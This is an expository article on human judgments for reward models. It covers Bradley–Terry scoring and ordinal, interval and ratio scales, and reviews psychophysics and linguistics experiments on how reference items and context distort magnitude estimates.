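# Cardinal Human Judgments for Reward Models: Reference Items, Ratio Consistency and the Bradley–Terry Model

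## Reward models and the kinds of scale a judgment can have

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response to a prompt a single number, called its score or reward, which estimates how good people would find the response. Developers of large language models, which write text in response to prompts, build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a tactful reply or a good summary, but almost anybody can read two replies and choose between them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow requests, collect human judgments of its responses, and train the reward model on those judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

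The human judgments are usually ordinal, meaning that a rater reports only which of two responses is better. A cardinal judgment would also give how much better it is, as a difference or a ratio. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace RLHF back to an old assumption in economics and philosophy that every preference has a measurable size. A minority of economists reject that assumption. The narrower question that matters for reward models is whether a person who likes one answer much more than another can put a dependable number on the strength of that preference.

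### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a score r and makes the probability that a rater picks A over B depend on the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the exponential is exp(−1), about 0.37, and the probability that A is preferred to B is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives about 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

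*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers build the reward model. They take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. They run the prompt through the model twice, once with the response the rater chose and once with the response the rater rejected, and then compute a loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs, which widens the score gaps that agree with the raters and narrows or reverses those that don't.

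The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so the zero of a reward model is arbitrary and the training data cannot determine it. The gap is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. The model can also be written with a positive strength p = exp(r) for each item, which makes the probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). A gap of 0.69 in score is a ratio of 2 in strength, and A wins two comparisons out of three. This ratio describes the odds of a choice, and it takes a further assumption to conclude that A is twice as good or to say how much anyone values the difference.

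No rater supplied the gap either. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF has to infer preference strength entirely from how the network generalizes across comparisons. Cardinal judgments would replace that inference with strengths that people report.

### Where the size of a reward matters

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which response the user gets.

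The overall level of each prompt's scores matters when responses to different prompts are compared. Lambert gives an example of rejection sampling, in which developers retrain a language model on its own best responses. Five prompts have four responses each. The best responses to each prompt score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The best five of all twenty score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.2 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would leave every comparison within that prompt unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry model would fit equally well, but the prompt's best response would now score 0.8 and belong among the best five. A trained reward model will give each prompt's scores some level, but if raters only compare responses to the same prompt, their judgments provide no evidence about what that level should be.

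The main use of a reward model is to train the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. Developers look for the policy π that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π_ref; a constant β sets how heavy the penalty is. Without the penalty the policy would soon find odd texts that the reward model overrates. Lambert derives the solution:

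π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt and y a response. The new policy multiplies the old probability of each response by an exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the expression for response A by the one for response B shows that the new odds between them are the old odds times exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If the starting model is equally likely to write either and β is 0.5, a reward gap of 1 makes A about 7 times as likely as B, and a gap of 2 makes it about 55 times as likely. Both gaps rank A above B, but they produce noticeably different policies, and the one with the smaller gap still writes B occasionally.

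The level of the rewards is lost here too. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, checks this on a toy problem in which an operator either keeps or replaces an engine. At low mileage, keeping the engine has a reward of 1.0 and replacing it has a reward of −0.5. Rawat computes the best policy from these rewards, then infers the rewards from that policy and gets 0.24 and −1.26. The gap is still 1.5, but both rewards are 0.76 lower. At high mileage the gap is also unchanged, and both rewards are 0.10 higher.

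That formula assumes the policy can improve on one prompt without affecting the rest. Real policies use the same weights for every prompt, so a change that helps with one request may hurt with another. The training objective averages reward over prompts, so a large gain on one can outweigh small losses on several others. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), one model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100, while its rival has better style on two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. The rival wins two comparisons out of three but is plainly the worse model. For rewards to settle such trade-offs correctly, a gain of 5 must be worth exactly five gains of 1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the model people would prefer.

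Training does seem to improve performance on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization, a method that fits the policy to paired choices without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Some of these increases may reflect overfitting or noise rather than a forced trade between prompts, and one run is not enough to tell.

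A ranking of outcomes is also not enough to decide whether a risk is worth taking. Kaufmann and colleagues imagine an AI system that can take a safe, mediocre action or a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. If the catastrophe is 9 units worse than the mediocre outcome and the good outcome is 1 unit better, the risky action is worth taking only when the chance of catastrophe is under 10%. If the good outcome is 3 units better, the limit rises to 25%, even though the ranking of the three outcomes is the same. The strength of preferences can also reveal a ranking. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, and their preferences come from a single underlying scale, we can infer that they prefer B to C without asking them to compare the two.

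A reward used in training has to get the relative sizes of differences between responses right. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which may be different for every prompt. The unit must therefore be the same for all prompts, but the zero can vary. Bradley–Terry scores also allow a different zero for each prompt. It is harder to tell whether their unit, a step in log-odds, represents the same difference in quality on a medical question as on a request for a limerick.

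### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the vocabulary for kinds of scale in the 1940s, during a dispute over whether sensations can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated the question for seven years and agreed on very little. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed that measurement is any assignment of numbers to things according to a rule, and that the useful question is which kind of scale the rule produces. The kind of scale depends on how the numbers can be changed while keeping the scale valid.

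On an ordinal scale any change that keeps the order is harmless. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers record only which is harder. On an interval scale equal differences stand for equal amounts, and one may multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as in going from Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, such as length, one may only multiply, because zero already means none of the quantity. (Stevens had a fourth kind, the nominal scale, for numbers that merely label things, like those on football shirts.)

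Ratios of temperatures depend on where the scale puts its zero, but ratios of temperature differences do not. A room at 20 °C has twice the number of a room at 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the two rooms are at 68 and 50 degrees, which is not a ratio of two to one. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is twice a rise from 20 to 25 °C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 18 and 9 degrees, which is still two to one. Narens and Mausfeld (1992) follow Stevens in calling a relationship meaningful when a permitted change of scale leaves it unchanged. A meaningful claim can still be false. The short note *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes Roberts's example of a man who claims to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. His claim is meaningful because it is false in both pounds and kilograms, so the change of unit does not affect whether it is true.

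Statisticians have argued about this scheme ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to its revival as a guide for designing statistical software. The point about zeros does not depend on who is right.

Some sensations seem to have a zero, as loudness does at silence. Stevens counted the sone scale of loudness, which rests on listeners' judgments of the loudness ratio between two tones, as a proper ratio scale, within the limits of error. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, a conference abstract about experiments in which people rate how acceptable sentences sound, contrasts physical stimuli, which can be absent, with acceptability, which has no obvious zero point. Participants are still asked for answers such as "twice as acceptable", so they must invent a zero of their own.

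The quality of a chatbot's answer does not seem to have a natural zero. A blank page is not the lowest point, since an answer that confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine is worse. Suppose one rater still uses a blank page as zero and scores responses A, B and C at 10, 15 and 25. A second rater sees the same qualities but measures from a barely adequate answer, 5 units higher, and scores them at 5, 10 and 20. The first rater would say B is one and a half times as good as A, and the second would say it is twice as good, though they differ only in where they put the zero. Both would say the improvement from B to C is twice the improvement from A to B.

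Improvements have a zero that everyone shares, which is no improvement. Stevens made the same point about time. Calendar dates form an interval scale, but the periods between them form a ratio scale, so one period can be twice as long as another. Likewise, "this improvement is worth twice that one" is a meaningful claim about texts even if "this text is twice as good as that one" is not, and training a policy requires the first kind of claim. Experiments are needed to show whether people can make such claims reliably, and most existing ones asked for the second kind.

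### Two ways of asking for a ratio

Magnitude estimation comes from Stevens's field, psychophysics, which studies how sensation depends on physical stimuli. In Hanover College's online demonstration, the experimenter plays a tone and gives it a number, say 20, and the listener rates further tones against it. A tone that seems twice as intense gets 40, a slightly weaker one might get 15, and a much weaker one 5. Linguists adopted the method for judging sentences, often letting the participant choose the first number.

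The terms are used inconsistently. The first tone is the reference item, which psychophysicists call the standard and researchers on language models often call the anchor. The number attached to it is the modulus. Hanover College uses "modulus" for the tone itself, and WebExp, software from Edinburgh for running experiments online, has a "modulus item" and a "modulus number". The distinction matters because an experimenter can change either the tone or the number (from 20 to 100, for example) while keeping the other fixed, and these are separate experiments. WebExp also classes the resulting data as interval-scale, although a participant who finds a sentence three times as acceptable is supposed to give it three times the number.

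The second method uses no fixed reference item. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a decision-making procedure devised by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, a person judges the ratio between every two items on a list, and the resulting table of answers is used to calculate one weight per item. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri, in *Estimation of Separable Representations in Psychophysical Experiments*, study direct ratio judgments of this kind and note that several psychophysical theories, including Stevens's, predict that people perceive the ratio with some distortion.

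Four items make six pairs, but three well-chosen ratios are enough to place all four, so the other three can be used to check consistency. If a person judges A to be twice B and B to be three times C, then A should be six times C. This property is called cardinal consistency, and an answer of 4 would violate it. The AHP's consistency ratio (CR) measures how far the whole table departs from cardinal consistency, relative to tables of random numbers. One round of magnitude estimation against a single reference item produces no extra ratios to check, so its numbers are always consistent with one another, however poor they are.

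Anyone who wants to train a reward model on numbers from either method therefore needs to know whether a different reference item would have changed them. For the tables, they also need to know what a consistency index shows about the person who filled them in, since a bad value might come from carelessness, the answer scale or the items themselves. If the numbers turn out to be unreliable, does that count against the Bradley–Terry model, which does not require them, or against the proposals to replace it?

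## What a reference item does in a ratio judgment

Reason, in *Some Further Procedural Factors Influencing the Slope of the Loudness Function*, used magnitude estimation to study loudness, playing listeners a 50 dB tone that counted as 10 and having them judge the same tone at six levels from 50 to 100 dB. A listener who did exactly what the instructions ask would follow a simple formula:

response = modulus × (perceived value of item / perceived value of reference)

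Suppose three tones have perceived loudnesses of 4, 8 and 12 in some unit. With the quietest tone as the reference and a modulus of 10, the answers are 10, 20 and 30. Raising the modulus to 100 makes them 100, 200 and 300. With the middle tone as the reference and a modulus of 10, they are 5, 10 and 15. In all three cases, the loudest tone gets one and a half times the number of the middle one. In general, changing the modulus from m to m′ multiplies every answer by m′/m, and changing the reference multiplies every answer by the perceived value of the old reference divided by that of the new one.

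This rescaling is harmless if all the items share a reference, but it would matter for a reward model if each prompt had its own reference response. If one prompt's reference is twice as good as another's and both count as 100, the same improvement adds twice as many points on the prompt with the weaker reference. The unit then differs between prompts, but Whitfill and Slocum's proof requires it to be the same. Taking logarithms would turn this factor into a constant added to all of a prompt's scores, which the proof allows. But a step from 1 to 2 would then count the same as a step from 10 to 20, which is a different claim about what people value.

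### Moving the reference or its number

Psychophysicists test the formula with the power law, Stevens's proposal that perceived magnitude is proportional to physical intensity raised to some exponent β. If both hold exactly, a tone 16 times as intense as the reference gets 16^β times the modulus, which is about 3 times if β is 0.4, 4 times if it is 0.5, and about 5.3 times if it is 0.6. Under the formula, changing the reference or the modulus only multiplies every answer by a constant, which leaves β unchanged. An exponent that depends on either one is therefore evidence against the formula.

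Stevens noticed in 1956 that the loudness scale depended nonlinearly on the modulus, and he suspected that listeners were mixing two judgments. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, quote his description of a listener who wants to report both that a tone is five times louder than the standard and that "it is also a very loud tone indeed". A listener who already has a number in mind for a very loud tone will have trouble if the modulus implies a different one.

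In 1955, Engen and Levy asked 60 people to judge weights and brightnesses against a low, a middle or a high standard. The exponent was highest with the middle one, according to Bernasconi and Seri (2016), in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?*. Macmillan, Moschetto and Bialostozky (1974), in *Size judgment*, likewise got a larger exponent when the standard lay at the average of the items than when it lay far to either side. They also found that using a standard, rather than none, raised the exponent for size. Hellman and Zwislocki (1961), in *Some Factors Affecting the Estimation of Loudness*, varied both the level of the reference tone and the number attached to it. Certain pairs of level and number gave a reasonably unbiased loudness function, down to 4 dB above the threshold of hearing, whereas any pair would have done so if the ideal formula held.

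Bernasconi and Seri explain how the position of the reference can change an exponent without any change in what people perceive. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent β. They replotted experiments by Luce and Mo from 1965, in which each person judged weights or sounds against a fixed standard, and found that the individual curves were bent. Most were concave below the standard, and many were convex just above it. The slope of a straight line fitted to a bent curve depends on which part of the curve the items cover. The bends differ a good deal between people, so averaging hides them. In the data of Macmillan and colleagues, the correlation between log stimulus and log response averaged 0.972 for individuals and exceeded 0.99 for every group.

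Even when a reference item biases people's judgments, the ratio between two judged items can still be correct. Fagot and Pokorny (1989), in *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents*, had 12 people judge nine weights and nine tones against three different references, each assigned the value 100. In their model, each reference has two bias factors, one for items above it and one for items below. Suppose a reference has a perceived loudness of 10 and a bias factor of 0.8 for louder tones. People should rate tones of 20 and 30 as 200 and 300, but they rate them as 160 and 240. Both ratings are wrong relative to the reference, but the ratio between them is still 1.5, which is correct for the two tones. The bias factor cancels whenever both items are on the same side of the reference.

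When Fagot and Pokorny ignored these biases, the exponents varied with the standard as in earlier studies, but the variation almost disappeared once they included them. This is encouraging for anyone who needs only the ratios between items, although 12 people judging weights and tones provide little evidence for a general rule. Estimating the biases also requires several references, so an experiment with one reference can't test the model properly.

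The same 12 people also judged the items with no reference. For loudness, the average exponent hardly differed (0.41 with a reference and 0.42 without), but for heaviness it was 1.35 with a reference and 1.02 without. By those figures, a weight twice as heavy as another feels about 2.5 times as heavy with a reference and about twice as heavy without one. Everyone did the task without a reference first, so practice may account for part of the gap.

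### The other items in the set

People also judge an item against everything else they expect to see. The exponent tends to be smaller when the items cover a wider range, and Bernasconi and Seri cite Poulton's 1968 estimate that range alone explains about a third of the variance in Stevens's table of exponents. As an extreme example, suppose people always spread their answers from 1 to 100, whatever the items. The exponent would be 2 if the strongest item were 10 times as intense as the weakest, and 0.67 if it were 1,000 times as intense. People's answers aren't quite that fixed, and most of the evidence comes from group averages. Pradhan and Hoffman analyzed people individually and found little sign of the range effect, but they did confirm the effect of the reference's position.

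Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, gave each participant a sheet of 11 squares filled with dots and asked how dark each one looked relative to a standard square, which was called 100. Six squares, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots, appeared on every sheet. The other five were either mostly light, with 14 to 23 dots, or mostly dark, with 47 to 77. The experimenters also varied which square was the standard (12, 18 or 27 dots) and the highest example rating in the instructions, either 300 ("3 times as dark") or 900 ("9 times as dark"). A different group of students judged the squares in each of the 12 conditions, 363 students in all.

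When most squares on the sheet were light, the answers for 12 and 18 dots were further apart than the answers for 60 and 90. This reversed when most squares were dark. People seem to spread their numbers out where the items are crowded. Participants also gave much higher numbers when the examples went up to 900, though both sets of instructions encouraged them to go beyond the examples if they wished. Mellers and Birnbaum conclude that a participant's freedom to choose the range of answers is "largely illusory".

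The choice of standard also made a large difference. In the groups whose examples went up to 900, judgments against the 27-dot standard implied that the 90-dot square was 15.9 times as dark as the 12-dot square. People who used the 12-dot square as their standard put it at about 7.5 times. Under the ideal formula, the two figures would be the same.

Judgments of single items can't show whether the extra squares changed how dark the patterns looked or only the numbers people chose for them, so Mellers and Birnbaum ran a second experiment in which 80 people judged pairs. Each person saw all 121 left–right pairings of the 11 squares and rated either the "ratio" or the "difference" in darkness. If the extra squares had changed how dark the patterns looked, people with mostly light sheets should have ranked the gap between 12 and 18 dots above the gap between 60 and 90, and people with mostly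 dark sheets should have ranked it below. But the ranking of pairs was nearly the same for both sheets, so the extra squares had changed how people turned darkness into numbers, not how dark the patterns looked. The ranking was also nearly the same whether people judged "ratios" or "differences", which suggests that they made the same kind of comparison in both tasks.

In this second experiment, every participant judged against many standards, and the judged ratios multiplied together roughly as they should, although this property failed in later, stricter tests with loudness. So at least part of the mismatch between 15.9 and 7.5 came from comparing groups who had settled on different ways of using numbers. In a third experiment, however, people compared the darkness of dots with the size of circles, and the range and spacing of the dot patterns did alter the perceived values that Mellers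 and Birnbaum inferred. Weighing one answer's accuracy against another's tact seems closer to comparing dots with circles than to comparing dots with dots.

### Dropping the reference

If reference items cause trouble, researchers can leave them out. Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, describes a version of magnitude estimation in which the observer picks the modulus, and warns that restrictions on observers often cause bias. His results with freely chosen numbers agreed best with the scales he considered least biased. He still rescaled everyone's answers to a common modulus, so only the ratios counted.

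In 1980, Zwislocki and Goodman described a method called absolute magnitude estimation. They used no reference or modulus, and told people to judge each item on its own by giving it whatever number seemed to match. They held that people already have a fixed connection between numbers and sensations, so the numbers themselves carry information, not only their ratios. This claim is stronger than Stevens's, because an absolute scale doesn't allow the change of unit that a ratio scale does. If they were right, raters would need no shared reference, because a 20 from one rater would mean the same as a 20 from any other.

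Mellers tested the method by varying the spacing of the items, and the estimates shifted with the spacing both with and without a standard and modulus. Dropping the standard made the answers more variable, which makes context effects harder to detect. An experiment that uses the absolute method and finds no context effect may therefore have been too noisy to find one.

In Foley and colleagues' first experiment, 40 students judged the areas of triangles projected on a screen, without a standard or modulus. Each group started with a different part of the size range, and the lines fitted to their earliest answers differ widely. Students who had seen only triangles of 1.5 to 24 cm² gave the largest about 4.4, while students who had seen only triangles of 48 to 768 cm² gave the smallest about 2.4, though it was twice as big as the 24 cm² triangle.

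Reviewers objected that the instructions differed slightly from Zwislocki and Goodman's, and that moving the projector partway through might have affected the answers. Foley and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 20 students, two fixed projectors and instructions to match the felt size of the number to the felt size of the triangle. Half of the students judged the five smallest triangles first, and half judged the five largest first. For the five largest, the typical answer was about 54 from students who had started with the small triangles and about 14 from students who had started with the large ones. The gap for the five smallest was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. People apparently start near the middle of the numbers they like to use, leaving room on both sides, and then try to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

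Zwislocki and Goodman's data contain similar effects. They had called the influence of the first tone on later judgments small but systematic. Foley and colleagues read the values off the published graph and found that the average answer for an 80 dB tone ranged from about 17 to about 80, depending on which tone came first.

Zwislocki had answered this kind of criticism in 1983. He wrote that even physical laws hold only under specified conditions, so one set of conditions that yields an absolute scale is enough to show that the scale exists, and finding others that spoil it proves little. The logic is sound, and it fits his earlier finding with Hellman that some pairs of reference and number work well. Foley and colleagues reply that their conditions were close to Zwislocki and Goodman's but their results were very different. A more practical problem for anyone using the method on new items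 is knowing whether the conditions are right. An experimenter can compare judgments of tones with sound levels, but no instrument can measure the quality of a written answer.

Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Foley and colleagues would still avoid a standard and modulus, though they see little other benefit in the absolute method. Fagot and Pokorny would keep the standard and model its bias. They point out that judgments without a standard also have context effects. Exponents from the low and high parts of their range differed far more than corrected exponents from different standards. Fagot and Pokorny's approach looks better for ratings that will be pooled across raters, because the bias from a reference can be corrected when the reference is known.

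### Telling the causes apart

Suppose an experimenter replaces a quiet reference tone with a loud one, still calls it 100, and finds that the ratios between the answers have changed. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the possible causes. The number 100 may pull answers toward itself differently now that it belongs to a louder tone. Most of the other tones now lie below the reference, which changes the part of the range where people spread out their numbers. People also hear the loud tone just before each judgment, and their previous answer was probably lower than it would have been with the quiet reference. Finally, they now choose among favorite numbers like 50, 33 and 25 instead of 200, 300 and 400.

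To isolate the effect of the modulus, the experimenter can pair each of two references with each of two moduli and divide every answer by its modulus. Hellman and Zwislocki varied both the reference and the modulus, which makes this comparison possible. Under the ideal formula, the results for a given reference should be identical for both moduli. The example answers in the instructions have to change in proportion to the modulus, because Mellers and Birnbaum's participants were so sensitive to the examples.

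A new modulus also changes which ratios are easy to express. One and a quarter times the reference is 125 if the modulus is 100, but 12.5 if it is 10, and many people will say 12 or 13. Bernasconi and Seri count rounding as part of the random error in their model, which is reasonable if people round up as often as down for each item. But if everybody rounds 12.5 to 13, the rounding is a bias. Individual answers can help distinguish rounding from a pull toward the modulus, because rounding makes answers cluster on a few numbers, whereas a pull should also move the answers in between. Stevens describes a task without numbers, in which people adjust two tones until the ratio of their loudnesses matches the ratio of two brightnesses. If the reference still had an effect in such a task, habits with numbers could not be the cause.

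Testing the effects of range and spacing requires the dot-pattern design, in which some items appear in every condition while the others change, and the analysis uses only the shared items. Pair judgments can then be used to tell whether the context changed what people perceived or how they used numbers.

The influence of the previous trial is harder to remove. Fagot and Pokorny cite sequence effects in loudness judgments made with no standard or modulus, and Foley and colleagues note that telling people to judge each item independently does not eliminate such effects. If each person sees the items in a different random order, an analyst can estimate how much each answer depends on the one before. DeCarlo and Cross (1990) use regression models for this in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*. The triangle experiments can't separate the effects of sequence and range, because the first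 block gave each group both a history of judgments and an idea of the range. In the cleanest design, each person makes a single judgment, with no previous answer and no set of items to spread numbers over. With random assignment, any difference between groups beyond chance must then come from the reference, the number assigned to it or the instructions. This design needs a great many people, and the analyst can't check whether one person's ratios are consistent with each other.

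## Changing the reference item when people judge text

Researchers can't check people's numerical judgments of text against a physical quantity, but they can change the reference item and see whether the numbers change as the formula predicts. The clearest test comes from linguistics.

Magnitude estimation reached linguistics in 1996, when Bard, Robertson and Sorace proposed it for measuring acceptability, or how natural a sentence sounds to a native speaker. Linguists had usually asked for a yes or no, or for a score on a short scale such as 1 to 7. *A Program for Experimental Syntax* (Sprouse, 2007) sets out the case for the change. A fixed scale forces people to give equal scores to sentences they can tell apart, and Bard and colleagues' participants tended to distinguish more than seven levels. Magnitude estimation also uses the reference sentence as a unit of measurement, so the distances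 between scores should be meaningful. Although acceptability has no zero point, Bard and colleagues expected people who tried to judge ratios to produce at least an interval scale.

In one experiment, people judged the same sentences once with numbers and once by drawing lines of proportional length, and the two sets of answers agreed. Sprouse accepts this result but disputes that it shows people's scales have even steps, because a person could use the same uneven steps for both numbers and lines.

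### Two reference sentences

Sprouse ran two experiments that differed only in the reference sentence. In the first it was "What did you ask if Larry had bought?" and in the second "What did you say Larry bought a shirt and?" Both are ungrammatical. The second is a coordinate-structure violation, because it asks about only one part of a phrase joined by "and". Participants in both experiments judged the same 40 ungrammatical questions, five of each of eight kinds, and the same ten grammatical sentences. According to a shorter account, *Continuous Acceptability, Categorical Grammaticality, and Experimental Syntax* (2007), 22 students judged against the first reference and 31 against the second. None had formal training in linguistics.

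Sprouse divided every answer by the number given to the reference, so the reference counts as 1. With the first reference, coordinate-structure violations averaged 0.65. Whether-islands, which are questions about something inside a clause that begins with "whether", averaged 0.89. When a coordinate-structure violation becomes the reference, its value rises from 0.65 to 1, and under the ideal formula every other value should also be divided by 0.65. Whether-islands should therefore average 0.89/0.65 = 1.37, but they averaged 0.98.

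| Example of the violation | First reference | Predicted for second | Observed with second |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you wonder whether Sharon spilled by accident? | 0.89 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| What did you doubt the claim that Jesse invented? | 0.79 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| How much did Mary saw that you earned money? | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| What did Sarah meet the mechanic who fixed quickly? | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
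| What does Jeff do the housework because Cindy injured? | 0.69 | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| What did Sarah claim she wrote the article and? | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| What does that you bought anger the other students? | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| What will to admit in public be easier someday? | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The observed values differ from their predictions by factors ranging from 0.72 for the whether-islands to 1.02 for the coordinate-structure violations. If the second group had only used a different unit, the factor would be the same for every value.

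Perhaps, as Sprouse suggests, the participants invented a different zero for the second reference. The ratios between differences would then have stayed the same, but the averages don't fit this explanation well either. With the first reference, the whether-islands scored 0.19 higher than the question about the mechanic, which in turn scored 0.18 higher than the worst kind of question, so the two steps were about equal. With the second reference, the steps were 0.08 and 0.24. Some of that change must be sampling error, since the groups were small, but the averages alone don't show how much.

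Featherston had already dealt with personal zeros in 2005 by converting each participant's answers to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations an answer is from that participant's average. This removes differences in zero and unit between participants, but it can't correct uneven steps within a participant's scale.

The direction of the differences was more stable. Sprouse tested three contrasts between kinds of violation, and all three went in the same direction and were statistically significant in both experiments. But the test statistic for whether-islands against questions like the one about the mechanic fell from 4.88 in the first experiment to 1.70 in the second, which with 31 people is significant at the 5% level only in a one-tailed test. Some kinds of violation also changed places in the order of the averages. For example, coordinate-structure violations ranked sixth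 of the eight kinds with the first reference and second when the reference was itself a coordinate-structure violation.

The sentence seemed to have gained acceptability "by virtue of being the reference sentence". Whether-islands should have scored 37% above it but scored about the same. When Sprouse averaged the logarithms of the answers, only the grammatical sentences scored above the reference in either experiment. (Averaging logarithms can remove a raw average of 1.04. For example, answers of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, but their logarithms average zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.) Sprouse concludes that people treated the reference as the upper limit for bad sentences instead of using it as a unit, and takes this as a sign that speakers sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical even when nobody asks them to.

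Another possible explanation, which Sprouse suggested later and Weskott and Fanselow mention in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, is that seeing the same reference repeatedly may make it easier to process. If so, a grammatical reference should also benefit from repetition, which a ceiling for ungrammatical sentences would not predict. Neither experiment used a grammatical reference. The first reference was also not one of the eight kinds of sentence being judged, so there is no independent estimate of how good it should have looked. Different students took part in the two experiments, so differences between the groups could explain some of the mismatch. Sprouse says that further studies with other references are needed to show whether the pattern is general.

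The abstract *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, which covers the same two experiments, concludes that the distances people report are stable at most for one participant and one reference sentence. Most linguistic theories predict only which of two sentences is better, so this instability matters little to them. It matters more for work such as Keller's *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* (2003), which treats acceptability like brightness or loudness. Sprouse suggests that the numerical weights Keller has tried to calculate for grammatical rules may need to be estimated again with a variety of references. Reward models face the same problem because the size of a reward matters. If a reply also gained from being the reference, a developer who took its score of 100 at face value would rate it too highly and undervalue other replies of the same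 quality.

### Magnitude estimation against simpler scales

Even if the numbers aren't ratios, they might still carry more information than a yes-or-no answer or a score from 1 to 7. Weskott and Fanselow tested this with German word order. German allows an object to come before the subject, but people find such sentences less acceptable out of context, so a good measure should detect the difference without much noise.

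In the first two experiments, one group of 48 students gave yes-or-no judgments in one session and 7-point judgments in another, two weeks apart. A second group of 48 gave yes-or-no judgments and magnitude estimates. To make these estimates, they chose their own number for a reference sentence of medium acceptability, which stayed the same throughout. Weskott and Fanselow calculated how much of the variation in the average judgments word order explained. In the first experiment, it explained between 95% and 98% for every method. In the second, which used a subtler change of word order, it explained between 91% and 96% for magnitude estimation, the 7-point scale and one set of yes-or-no judgments, and 83% for the other set.

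In the third experiment, 24 new students judged three word orders with both the 7-point scale and magnitude estimation. The two methods did equally well when Weskott and Fanselow averaged over students and compared sentences. But when they averaged over sentences and compared students, word order explained 79.3% of the variation on the 7-point scale and only 54.4% in the magnitude estimates. This is probably because students who can choose any number use numbers differently, and those differences disappear only when the estimates are averaged over many students.

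All three experiments measured how well a method detects a difference that linguists already knew about, so they don't show whether the 7-point scale has even steps. But they remove one reason for preferring magnitude estimation, because a simpler task detected the same differences just as well, and in one case with less noise.

A much larger comparison comes from research on search engines. In *Cheap IR Evaluation*, Roitero (2020) had online workers use a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how relevant 4,269 documents were to 18 search topics. Maddalena and colleagues had earlier collected magnitude estimates for the same documents. Expert assessors from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, had also labeled the documents relevant or not relevant, and another set of labels rated them on four levels, from not relevant to highly relevant.

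Roitero checked how often workers and experts ordered a pair of documents the same way. Slider judgments matched the experts' order more often than magnitude estimates did, whether each document had one judgment or ten. The two methods produced very similar rankings of search engines. Workers took longer over their first few magnitude estimates but, with practice, became faster than the slider users.

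The main worry about a slider is that people may reach the end of it and want a more extreme number. Workers chose exactly 0 or 100 in 41% of their judgments. Roitero counted the cases in which a worker chose an end point they had already used for another document in the same batch. These made up 31% of the judgments that could have had the problem. That is an upper limit, since a worker may have thought two documents were equally irrelevant.

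For anyone who needs cardinal judgments, the most important difference between the two methods was the spacing of the scores. Both sets of scores rose across the four levels of relevance. The magnitude estimates rose faster and faster, so their biggest steps were near the top. The slider scores rose steeply at first and then flattened, so their biggest step was from not relevant to marginally relevant. Roitero prefers the slider partly because its spacing fits the definition of the four levels, in which even a marginally relevant document is much better than an irrelevant one. That is a sensible reason for choosing a scale for search engines, but the definition is a decision about what should count, so it can't show which set of numbers better reflects what the workers perceived.

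### Ratings of machine-written text

Researchers who build text generators turned to magnitude estimation because their raters disagreed so much. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), Novikova and colleagues had three online workers score each generated sentence on 6-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.45.

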